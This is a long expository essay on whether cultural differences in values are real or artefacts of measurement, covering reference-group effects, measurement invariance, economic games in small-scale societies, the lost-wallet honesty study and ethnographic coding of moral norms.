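| Comparison | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
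| None specified | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With the other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

When asked to compare themselves with people in the other country, the Canadians scored clearly higher on independence and the Japanese clearly higher on interdependence. Without that instruction, the Canadians scored slightly higher even on interdependence, though the gap could have been due to chance.

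These instructions may have prompted people to repeat stereotypes. Some critics argue that the common view of Japan is an outdated stereotype, formed when the state pressed people to act collectively before and during the Second World War. The 14 experts could hold the same stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore used existing questionnaires that did not mention a comparison group for a third study. They reasoned that people living in one country would judge themselves by similar standards, so cultural differences should be easier to see within a country than between countries.

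The results fit this prediction. Subtracting each group's interdependence score from its independence score gives 0.27 for Canadians of European descent and −0.11 for those of Asian descent, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.36 between Japanese who had spent time in the West and those who had not, but only 0.04 between Canada and Japan as a whole.

Canadians scored higher than the Japanese on *both* scales. The reference-group effect cannot explain this by itself, because it can erase a difference between averages but cannot reverse one unless λ is greater than 1. Canadians may have scored higher because they agree more readily with statements, but the subtraction removes any such tendency, and the gap between the countries is still close to zero.

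Heine and colleagues know of no other theory that predicts this pattern. But people of Asian descent may stress family duty because they live among a majority that stresses it less. The gaps within each country, though statistically reliable, also accounted for at most 4% of the variance on either scale. Other evidence supports Heine and colleagues' theory. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* reports that behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness correlated strongly with countries' reputations for it, but not with people's self-ratings.

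Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute the reference group effect. In data from the World Values Survey and another international survey, people's average ratings of their own social and economic status rose strongly with national wealth. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, those in rich countries would not rate themselves higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that "upper class" means the same everywhere and that researchers can take cultural differences in ratings more nearly at face value.

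The result is good evidence against the extreme case in which λ is 1. But it does not rule out a λ of 0.5, which would halve every gap between national averages without changing the correlation with wealth. Status may also be unusually easy to judge by a worldwide standard, because people see foreign wealth on television, whereas few Canadians know how much the average Japanese person cares about obedience.

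### The test for measurement invariance

Researchers test for some of these distortions with a model of how each answer arises:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. The loading is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the score the model predicts for someone whose trait is zero. Researchers usually test invariance at three levels.

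| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which trait | Whether people's answers have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait is linked to something else, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

Suppose a question about obedience has a loading of 1 in two countries, but an intercept of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If the average trait is 3 in the first country and 2 in the second, both countries will have an average score of 4. Researchers can still compare the gap between old and young people across the two countries, because a one-unit difference in the trait adds one point to the score in both. If the loadings also differ, researchers can't make that comparison either.

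Nobody can observe the trait, so the test compares answers to several questions. If Brazilians and Swedes give the same answers to two questions about obedience but Brazilians score a point higher on a third, the third question probably has a different intercept. If Brazilians score a point higher on all three, the model treats this as a real difference in how much the two groups care about obedience. The scalar-level test can therefore miss a reference-group effect that shifts all the answers about obedience together.

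In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) looked for a real case in which the invariance test might miss a known problem. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with a questionnaire that people completed themselves. People may admit to trusting others less when there is no interviewer to impress, so answers from the two methods were probably not comparable. Bratt concludes that invariance does not guarantee that measures are equivalent.

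Even when scalar invariance holds, it justifies comparing only group averages. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that two people from different groups can have the same total score but different expected trait levels. For their expected levels to match, the groups must also have the same average trait level and equally reliable scores.

### How often surveys pass

Surveys of many countries rarely reach scalar invariance. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes an attempt to test the index of self-expression values that Inglehart and Welzel use to compare countries. The loadings and intercepts differed so much between countries that the statistical models did not converge. Bratt analysed answers to questions about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 European Social Survey countries, and found some support for metric invariance across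 countries but none for scalar invariance.

The pattern is similar in psychology more broadly. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that researchers had tested for invariance in only 4% of 929 published comparisons. Of 174 new tests run for the paper, 26% reached the scalar level and 58% failed completely. Many of these comparisons were between experimental groups, so the figures are only a rough guide to international surveys.

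*The Index of Emancipative Values* finds serious faults in Welzel's index as a whole, but it also finds that views on personal choices such as divorce and abortion can be compared across nations with a less strict form of the test. This is one of the few encouraging results, and these are among the subjects on which countries differ most. It suggests that the wide gaps between countries are not just caused by how the views were measured.

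### The dispute over failed tests

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that failed tests often reveal nothing about how people understand the questions. A main cause of failure, in their view, is the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country answers close to one end, there is little room for variation:

largest possible variance = (mean − lowest score) × (highest score − mean)

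The average ratings of sexual morality mentioned earlier were 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands on a scale from 1 to 10, so the variance can be at most 5.3 in Pakistan and 18.8 in the Netherlands. When answers can barely vary, the links between questions tend to weaken, and the loadings differ between the two countries even if Pakistanis and the Dutch understand every question in the same way.

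Welzel and colleagues also think these failures do little harm in practice, because an index that fails the test can still correlate as expected with other things, such as a country's institutions. Random errors largely cancel out in national averages. Welzel and Inglehart had already argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) that validity should be judged mainly by such outside correlations rather than by agreement between the questions.

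They can say this because they treat an index of values as formative, meaning that the answers make up the index. A measure of how much alcohol someone drinks is also formative. It adds up beer, wine and spirits, and it works even if beer drinkers avoid wine. The test for invariance assumes a reflective measure, in which an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues have not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and have ignored how hard it is to validate formative measures. They also dispute the claim about answers near the end of a scale, and argue that a measure can have all the expected relationships and still be biased. For example, if people in rich countries are more willing to disagree with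 an interviewer, they may reject more statements that favour obedience. An index of independence would then rise with national wealth even if people in rich and poor countries valued independence equally.

According to Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, adding up the answers requires the strong assumptions that there is no measurement error, that every question counts equally, and that people in all nations use the same scale and reference points. The last assumption rules out the reference-group effect.

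In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position. They agree that a single statistical test can mislead researchers, especially when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that results can fit a theory and still be biased. Welzel and two colleagues answered both critiques in *Against the Mainstream*, which offers a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on scales with fixed ends produce non-invariance.

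*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, traces the demand for invariance to tests used to select individuals, where an unfair question can keep someone out of a job or university. It argues that a measure of culture doesn't need invariance if it is valid for groups. A reply, *The mismeasure of comparability*, simulated intercepts that differ between countries. Correlations with outside measures generally became weaker and less stable, but they were too high when the bias ran in the same direction as the trait and too low when it ran against it. A strong correlation may therefore be partly due to bias. *Advancing Comparative Research*, a 2026 editorial, proposes a wider framework in which invariance is one of several conditions for a valid comparison.

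The two sides partly want different things from a survey. Welzel and colleagues want to compare societies, and an index can be useful for this even if it does not correspond to anything in an individual's mind. Meuleman and colleagues want to know whether the same trait produces the same answers everywhere. Their question matters more for the narrow-cluster claim, which is about what people care about and how far apart they are. Correlations with outside measures cannot establish how far apart people are. But Welzel and colleagues are right that failing the test does not show that people in different countries mean different things. Nor does it show whether the true gaps are larger or smaller than the measured ones.

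### Corrections and their costs

**Centring** each person's ratings on their own average may remove true differences along with the effects of answering habits, as Lee, Soutar and Louviere note in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. It can also create false differences. Suppose people in one country value both family and freedom at 6, while people in another value family at 6 and freedom at 4. After centring, family scores 0 in the first country and 1 in the second, although both value it equally.

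Centring does not remove a preference for the ends of the scale. Researchers can also divide each person's centred ratings by their standard deviation, but then someone with strong priorities looks the same as someone with weak ones. Neither step corrects the reference-group effect. People in a country may have high standards for obedience and low standards for independence, and subtracting one number from all the ratings can't correct for both.

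**Best-worst choices** replace ratings. Lee and colleagues showed 404 Western Australians a series of short lists of values and asked them to pick the most and the least important value in each. Another 202 people completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The score for each value was:

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

Benevolence ranked first and power last in both the ratings and the choices. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all had an average rating of 4.36, but the choices separated them slightly, with scores from 0.06 for security to 0.18 for self-direction. The choices also fitted Schwartz's circle better than the uncentred ratings did, though they predicted how often people reported various kinds of behaviour about as well as centred ratings. The choice questionnaire took 12 minutes less to complete, and only "most"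 and "least" need equivalents in every language.

Lee and colleagues say that their method achieves this without losing any information. But each list adds a point to one value and subtracts a point from another, so the scores, like rankings and centred ratings, don't show how much a person cares about the values overall. The method also doesn't prevent people from favouring what they lack. That tendency is one explanation for an earlier finding that Singaporean Chinese valued choosing their own goals more than Americans did, while Americans valued humility more.

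**Anchoring vignettes**, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004, are short descriptions of people for all respondents to rate. A questionnaire might describe Maria, who gives up a man she loves because her parents object, and ask how important obedience is to her. Respondents then rate themselves on the same scale. Two people in different countries may both rate themselves 4, but if one rates Maria 6 and the other rates her 3, the first cares less about obedience than Maria does and the second cares more. Researchers can compare where people stand relative to Maria instead of their raw ratings.

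This method addresses differences in standards, but it requires everyone to see the same amount of the value in Maria and to judge themselves by the standard they apply to her. The first condition is difficult to meet with values, because one reader may think Maria is devoted to her parents and another may think she is afraid of them. People who judge themselves more generously than others violate the second condition. The method also makes surveys longer, since three stories for each of Schwartz's ten values would add thirty ratings.

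**Approximate invariance** relaxes the test. A common version, called alignment, lets loadings and intercepts vary slightly between countries. For each loading or intercept, it finds the largest set of countries whose estimates are close enough to count as equal, then adjusts the national scores for the exceptions. Its developers first suggested that comparisons would usually be valid if no more than 20% of the loadings and intercepts were exceptions, and later allowed more.

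When Bratt applied alignment to questions about trust, under 20% were exceptions for social trust and between 20% and 41% for political trust. Yet plain national averages correlated with the adjusted scores at 0.98 or higher in every survey round, so the adjustment changed little overall. Bratt warns that one or two countries can be badly out of place even when the correlation is this high. Plain averages also made the results look more certain than they were.

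The adjusted scores depend on the sample and are no longer on the original scale, so researchers cannot directly compare them with scores from a separate analysis. Bratt also found that the exceptions varied considerably from round to round, even among the same 12 countries. Neither alignment nor the stricter test can detect a distortion that affects all the questions about a trait equally.

### Can these distortions explain the agreement between countries?

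Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and say they ruled out reference-group effects and response styles as explanations. Their case is strong for the order in which people rank values. If people judged themselves on each value only against their compatriots, every value would get the same middling average rating. But teachers around the world rated benevolence more than two points higher than power. A habit of agreeing would raise both ratings, so it cannot explain the gap either. Fischer and Schwartz also used three sets of data that measured values in different ways, so a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to have produced the agreement.

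It is harder to show from the three datasets that the differences between countries are as small as they look. All three rely on self-reports, so a partial reference-group effect could shrink the gaps in all of them, and their agreement does not rule this out.

A reference-group effect that halved every gap between countries would still leave the largest gaps visible. The clear differences in conformity that Fischer and Schwartz found therefore don't rule out a strong effect, since conformity may just be the value on which countries differ most. To settle the matter, researchers would need an outside standard, such as vignettes or observed behaviour, or a comparison of people from different cultures living in the same country, as in Heine and colleagues' third study. If the effect did halve every gap, a measured between-country share of 5% of the variation would correspond to a true share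 of about 17%, so most of the variation would still be among people from the same country.

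## What behaviour and ethnographic records show

Researchers can avoid several problems with questionnaires by watching what people do. A woman who divides a day's wages with a stranger doesn't need insight into her own values, and she doesn't have to rate herself on a scale or compare herself with her neighbours. If she doesn't know anyone is studying her, she also has no interviewer to impress.

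But each method relies on its own assumption. Researchers who compare how people in different societies divide money assume that everyone understands the task in the same way. Those who hand in "lost" wallets around the world to see whether they are returned assume that returning one takes about as much effort in Peru as in Denmark. Scholars who compare anthropologists' accounts assume that the anthropologists wrote down what mattered to the people they lived among. And behaviour alone doesn't reveal values, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

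### Dividing money in fifteen societies

The ultimatum game has two players, who play once and never learn who the other is. The experimenter gives the first player, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers part of it to the second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this and also cared only about money would offer as little as possible.

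University students rarely play this way. Their offers average 40% to 45% of the money, and the most common offer is half. They reject offers of 20% about half the time. Students in Pittsburgh, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played much alike, but in a 1996 experiment the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered an average of only 26%. The similarity among students may therefore not be a sign of a universal sense of fairness.

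*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether this was unusual by comparing 564 pairs of players from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stake was at least a day's local wages. The table shows eight of the societies.

| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
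| Lamalera (Indonesia) | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented by the researcher) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma | Herding | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Gardening | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Gardening | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
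| Quichua (Ecuador) | Gardening | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

People did not play as pure self-interest predicts in any society, but average offers varied far more than they do among students. Responders also differed. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers of *more* than half about as often as low ones.

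A player's society accounted for about 12% of the variance in offers. The researchers had sought out societies that live in very different ways, but most of the variation was among members of the same society. Some of that variation must be random, since each proposer made only one offer. If offers had a reliability of 0.6, the share of variance between societies would be about 20% after correcting for this randomness.

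The way a society made its living predicted its average offer, but age, sex, schooling and wealth generally did not predict what individuals offered. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people depend on cooperating with non-relatives, and by a measure of market integration that combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. Together the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variance between the societies' average offers. The field researchers produced most of the rankings subjectively, by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. However, an outside expert who did not know the results ranked political complexity almost exactly as Henrich did.

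Individuals with more experience of markets mostly did not make higher offers than their neighbours. People who worked for wages offered no more than others in six of the seven societies with data. Among the Tsimane, the village someone came from predicted their offer, but the village's distance from the nearest market town did not. These results count against one defence of the narrow-cluster claim, which is that people who trade with strangers or hunt in large crews have the same basic values as others but more reason to treat people fairly. If that were so, individuals with more market experience should also have offered more than their neighbours.

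Henrich and colleagues argue instead that people learn local norms and come to treat them as goals in themselves. If they are right, growing up in Lamalera or among the Machiguenga can give people different terminal values. The offers are compatible with this account but don't establish it, because someone can follow a norm without caring about it.

### What the players thought they were doing

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may reflect only a fear of rejection. Henrich and colleagues used responders' decisions to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most. In every society where they could make this estimate, the average offer was higher than that amount, though in some the gap could have been due to chance. An ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the gap. Even in the least extreme case they considered, the Shona of Zimbabwe would have had to dislike risk so much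 that they valued an even chance of winning $9 at only four cents.

Extreme pessimism about rejection could explain these offers, though. In six societies, including the Orma and the Machiguenga, the average offer was only slightly higher than a proposer would have made under the most pessimistic assumptions about which offers others might reject.

The dictator game removes this fear, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Henrich and colleagues ran it in three societies. The Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These gifts were between 60% and 86% of what each group had offered in the ultimatum game, so most of the ultimatum offer did not depend on the threat of rejection. Students give a similar average of 20% to 30%, but their most common gift is nothing, whereas few or none of the players in the three societies gave nothing.

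In earlier experiments elsewhere, raising the stakes to as much as three months' income made little difference to how people played, which suggests that people aren't generous only because little money is at stake. The effect of incomplete anonymity is harder to rule out. Players did not know each other's identity, but they did know the researcher, who had often lived nearby for years. Henrich tested whether this mattered by running the game with graduate students in Los Angeles whom he knew personally. They offered 48%, about the usual American figure, so familiarity with the experimenter can't by itself account for the Machiguenga's low offers.

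The researchers also varied the procedure from place to place. Some explained the game to a whole group and others to one person at a time, and in Lamalera they used cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling. In Ecuador, however, one researcher used the same procedure with the Quichua and the Achuar, who live together and often intermarry. He paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar still offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%, although these averages are imprecise because each group had only about 15 proposers.

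People may also recognise something from their own lives in a game. Henrich and colleagues ran a public goods game in some of the societies. Each player in a small group could put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increased by half or doubled and then divided equally among the players. The Orma immediately thought of the *harambee*, a community collection for things like a school or a road, and called the experiment "the harambee game". They expect wealthier households to give more to a harambee, and wealthier players did give more in the experiment. But wealth made no difference to what the Orma offered in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee.

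The Au and Gnau's refusal of generous offers probably has a similar explanation. In their villages, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a bad time or with political support, so people often refuse large gifts that they didn't ask for. The Aché share meat very widely, and the researcher explained the game's rules to them by comparing it to the way they divide an animal's fat. Their near-equal offers may therefore reflect what they consider proper when dividing meat, and they might have been less generous without the comparison.

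This limits what the games can reveal about values, since a rule that applies only to harambees is a norm rather than a value. Some evidence suggests that people's generosity carried over between situations. In the six societies that played both games, average ultimatum game offers correlated at 0.79 with average contributions to the common pot. But with only six societies, a correlation this strong could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

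### Imagined choices in 76 countries

Games for real money are too expensive to run with representative samples around the world, so Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, looked for survey questions that could replace them. In a validation study in Germany, people made a series of choices for real money and answered a wide range of survey questions. The researchers kept the questions that best predicted the paid choices and weighted them to make the combined prediction as accurate as possible.

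They then tested the questions in 22 countries, where one about punishing unfair behaviour confused some respondents because it didn't specify who the victim was. They replaced it with two questions, one about unfairness to the respondent and one about unfairness to someone else. In 2012 the polling company Gallup asked the final 12 questions to 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population.

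In four of the questions, respondents imagine a choice. They say, for example, how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or how expensive a present they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. To measure patience, the interviewer offers a sum today or a larger sum in a year, then raises or lowers the later sum depending on the answer. Five such choices place each person at one of 32 levels of patience. Falk and colleagues scaled the sums to the typical household income in each country so that their value to respondents would be comparable.

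The other eight questions ask people to assess themselves, for example by rating how willing they are to take revenge. The survey therefore only partly avoids self-description, and does so more for some traits than for others. In the table, positive reciprocity is the tendency to return favours, and negative reciprocity is the tendency to punish unfair treatment.

| Trait | Weight of imagined choices in the score | Between-country share of the variation |
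|---|---|---|
| Patience | 71% | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 64% | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 52% | 12.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 47% | 9.0% |
| Trust | 0% | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | 0% | 7.0% |

At least 86% of the variation in every trait is among people in the same country. If the country averages for a trait follow a normal curve, the between-country share also gives the typical difference between two countries:

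average d = 2 × √(share / (π × (1 − share)))

This comes to 0.31 for negative reciprocity and 0.45 for patience. The average d in the comparison of sixty countries, which used different questions, was 0.39.

The more a score depends on imagined choices, the more of its variation lies between countries. A reference-group effect would produce this pattern. People who rate their own vengefulness may compare themselves with others in their country, but they have less reason to do so when they decide how much of 1,000 euros to give away. If so, the true differences between countries in trust and vengefulness are larger than they appear. But the pattern rests on only six traits, which may simply vary between countries by different amounts. The trust score also comes from a single question, and random error in the answers would lower the share of its variation that lies between countries.

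Imagined choices can make countries look further apart for reasons that have nothing to do with values. The question about patience tells people to assume no inflation. Someone who has seen inflation wipe out her savings may find this hard and take the money today, however much she cares about her future. Trust, as Falk and colleagues point out, is at least partly a belief about other people.

The validation against paid choices is also limited because it took place in Germany. A question that predicts which Germans will give money away may not predict this in Tanzania, and even if it does, the national averages may not be comparable. Falk and colleagues provide some reassurance about the first problem. They found that people with higher altruism scores were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers in almost every country, and that more patient people were more likely to save.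 But respondents reported this behaviour themselves, which may make the links look stronger than they are.

National averages depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The World Values Survey asks people whether they resemble someone who thinks it is important to do something for the good of society. Across the 35 countries with data on both, average answers to this question correlated at only 0.20 with the altruism scores, which is weak enough to be due to chance. The two surveys' measures of trust correlated at 0.49. How altruistic a country appears may therefore depend on whether researchers ask about giving money away or about serving society.

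### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

People who answer a survey or play a game know that a researcher is studying them. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) studied people who didn't know this. They handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets, some with money and some without, at public and private institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries, and recorded whether the employee who took each wallet contacted its owner.

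Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with a modest sum, according to the University of Michigan, one of the universities behind the study. In 38 of the 40 countries, employees reported wallets with money more often than wallets without it. If money made no difference and each country were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 38 countries showing this pattern would be less than one in a billion.

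The Economist reports that when the researchers described the experiment to 299 Americans, most predicted the opposite of what happened. Professional economists also failed to predict the result. So a survey about other people's honesty would have been misleading, and the German students may likewise have misjudged how much other Germans want power.

In three countries, the researchers also tested a larger sum, about $94, and employees reported 72% of those wallets. The 51% is an average over all 40 countries, so the two figures are not directly comparable. According to The Economist, the reporting rate was about ten percentage points higher for the larger sum than for the smaller one.

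The share of lost wallets that people reported varied widely between countries. WJCT's *What Dropping 17,000 Wallets Around The Globe Can Teach Us About Honesty* gives rates of more than 80% in Denmark and a little over 10% in Peru for wallets with money. In China, employees reported fewer than 10% of empty wallets and more than twice that share of wallets with money, according to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*.

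These results can be separated into two parts:

share of wallets with money reported = share of empty wallets reported + effect of money

In nearly every country in the experiment, employees were more likely to report a wallet if it contained money, so the *direction* of the effect was almost universal. The *level*, meaning the proportion of wallets reported, differed greatly between countries.

A shared direction suggests that people in nearly all of these countries respond to some common consideration. Maréchal thinks they dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet full of money feels more like theft than ignoring an empty one. But a minority of people could produce this shared direction. An increase from 40% to 51% requires only that about one employee in nine would report a wallet with money but not an empty one. The other eight might always report a wallet or never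 do so.

The effect was fairly stable across countries, at around 11 percentage points, but its relative size depends on a country's starting rate. An increase of 11 points doubles a reporting rate of 10% but raises a rate of 70% by less than a sixth.

The share of employees in a country who contacted the wallet's owner may not accurately measure how much people there value honesty. An employee who puts the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner to come back is counted with those who kept it, though this may be the normal procedure in some places. The employees were also at work, and passers-by who find a wallet in the street might behave differently. Scientific American reports that the employee's age, access to a computer and the presence of witnesses or security cameras did not affect the results, which rules out some other explanations.

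Countries with more democratic politics, more primary education and moral norms that extend beyond one's own group tended to have higher reporting rates. Cohn says researchers do not know whether wealth makes people more honest or honesty makes countries richer. The differences between countries are so large that they probably reflect real differences in how people treat strangers' property, but the study cannot separate the effects of values from those of institutions and habits. Even across two countries with rates of 80% and 10%, about half of the variation in who reports a wallet is between people in the same country.

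### Seven kinds of cooperation

Anthropologists have spent more than a century describing societies that no survey has reached. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used these descriptions to test a theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory takes its list of problems from the part of game theory that deals with situations in which everyone can gain by cooperating. From these problems Curry and colleagues derived seven kinds of behaviour:

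- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting what others already possess

They predicted that people would consider each of the seven behaviours good wherever it arose. To test this, they had coders read passages from the ethnographic records of 60 societies and note whether each passage dealt with one of the behaviours and, if so, whether members of that society regarded it as good or bad. For example, if an anthropologist wrote that villagers admired a man for feeding the neighbour who had once fed him, coders would count this as a favourable judgment of returning favours.

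The judgments were overwhelmingly favourable, and most of the seven appeared in the records of most of the societies, in every region of the world. The theory's claim to universality is about whether the judgments are favourable, so a society whose people thought bravery wicked would count against it, but one in which anthropologists never mentioned bravery would not.

This is a sensible rule, because the records have many gaps. Suppose that every society praises bravery, but that each anthropologist has only a 30% chance of writing about it. If five anthropologists described each society independently, the records would still omit this praise in about 17% of societies (0.7⁵), and bravery would wrongly appear not to be a universal value.

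Anthropologists also choose what to write down, and this could distort the judgments as well as the gaps. They may describe unfamiliar ideas with familiar English words, so that a complicated duty to a mother's brother becomes "helping family". But an anthropologist who lived among people who despised bravery or thought it wrong to return a favour would have good reason to report it, so the scarcity of such reports is fairly good evidence that these societies are rare.

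A different objection is that the categories are broad enough to fit any society. This is a serious problem for the finding that most of the behaviours appear in most societies. Suppose a category covers ten practices, and 30% of societies praise each one, independently of the others. Then about 97% of societies will praise at least one, and the category will look almost universal even though none of the practices is common.

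Broad categories are less of a problem for the finding that people approve of the behaviours wherever they occur, because a broader category includes more acts that people might disapprove of. But the wording of some categories excludes disapproval. "Brave" is a term of praise, and an act that people condemned might be recorded as reckless instead. "Helping relatives" is a more neutral description, so agreement that it is good is more informative.

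Coders who record each behaviour separately cannot tell which one a society puts first when two conflict, such as when a woman must choose between helping her brother and deferring to the chief who wants him punished. Curry and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people everywhere recognise many of the same moral considerations, but weak evidence that they prioritise them similarly.

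An older analysis listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement indicates that the strength of one of these commitments, loyalty, can vary. People's loyalty to their local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but their loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the test to 256 societies by using software instead of human coders. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and measured how often those words appeared in the ethnographic texts. The results agreed with the earlier hand coding well enough for them to consider the dictionary valid. They again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies and in every region, with minor variations between regions and between ways of making a living.

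Including more societies makes it less likely that the original 60 were unusual. But both studies rely on what anthropologists chose to write, so selection remains a problem. Counting words also misses some of what a human reader would notice. A sentence saying that people feel no shame about stealing contains both "shame" and "stealing", so it could look like evidence of a rule against theft.

Folk tales reflect the anthropologist's interests less than other ethnographic records do, because people told them to one another. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Kindness to others, trust, guilt and moral rules that apply to everyone were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. This fits the higher offers that Henrich and colleagues found in societies with more trade. Enke also gives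 tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. However, how often a theme appears in stories is only a rough guide to how much people care about it, because they may also tell stories about virtues they find lacking.

### Accidents and excuses

Two societies can condemn the same act and still judge the people who commit it differently. In the disputed study mentioned earlier, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. In each story, a man struck someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, while in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Listeners rated on five-point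 scales how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

Overall, a deliberate or motivated act multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher by about 5. Barrett and colleagues' statistical model also includes an estimate of how much this effect differs between societies. On a logarithmic scale, the average is 1.62 and the standard deviation is 0.51. If the effects follow a normal curve, about 95% of societies should lie within two standard deviations of the average:

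smallest multiple = e^(1.62 − 1.02) ≈ 1.8

largest multiple = e^(1.62 + 1.02) ≈ 14

In nearly every society, then, people would judge deliberate wrongs more harshly, but intent would matter almost eight times as much in some societies as in others. Ten societies are too few to estimate that range precisely. The wallet results also shared a direction but varied in size.

Societies varied most in how they judged a man who took someone else's bag. For the ten societies combined, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 in this story, by 7 in the story of the poisoned well and by 1.5 in the story of the food taboo. But among the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa in the Pacific, it made little or no difference whether the man meant to steal the bag or mistook it for his own. An anthropologist might truthfully report that all ten societies condemn theft, and coders would then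 record agreement, even though the societies disagree about whether an honest mistake is an excuse.

In two societies, the Himba and Yasawa, intent had no statistically significant effect across all four stories. This does not establish that people there ignore intentions, because each society had only about 32 participants, so roughly 16 heard the deliberate or motivated version of any one story and 16 heard the other. The commentary by Cognition and Culture also alleges serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses in the study.

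Yasawa's results may differ for another reason too. Researchers have reported that some societies in its part of the Pacific discourage people from speculating about why others act as they do. Someone there might privately distinguish an accident from an attack and still think it improper to base a judgment on the difference. The villagers' reactions to a second set of stories are consistent with this. They largely excused a man who struck an attacker in self-defence, or who struck someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They did not excuse a man who was insane, or who had mistaken a playful scuffle for a real fight. A bystander could see the circumstances behind the first two excuses, but the last two depend on what was in the man's mind.

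People in virtually all ten societies treated self-defence and the fire as strong excuses, and in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa they even praised the man who defended himself. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some reasons for action into account, but that societies differ in which reasons count and for which wrongs. In another story, a man struck a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing this was praiseworthy, although his community thought otherwise. People in all ten societies judged him no less harshly for having different moral beliefs.

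## Why the same conduct can come from different values

Two employees each email the owner of a lost wallet. One cares a lot about other people's property but doubts the owner will ever read the message, while the other cares only a little but feels sure the owner will read it. A researcher who counts reported wallets records the same behavior for both, even though their values differ.

Better records would not remove this ambiguity. Someone who knew everything the two employees had ever done might still be unable to tell which of them cares more.

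### Belief times value

In the simplest model of choice, a person acts when:

believed chance of success × value placed on success > cost of acting

The table applies this to four people who are deciding whether to help a stranger.

| Person | Believed chance | Value | Product | Acts at a cost of 0.5 | Acts at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Boris | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
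| Carla | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| David | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | No | No |

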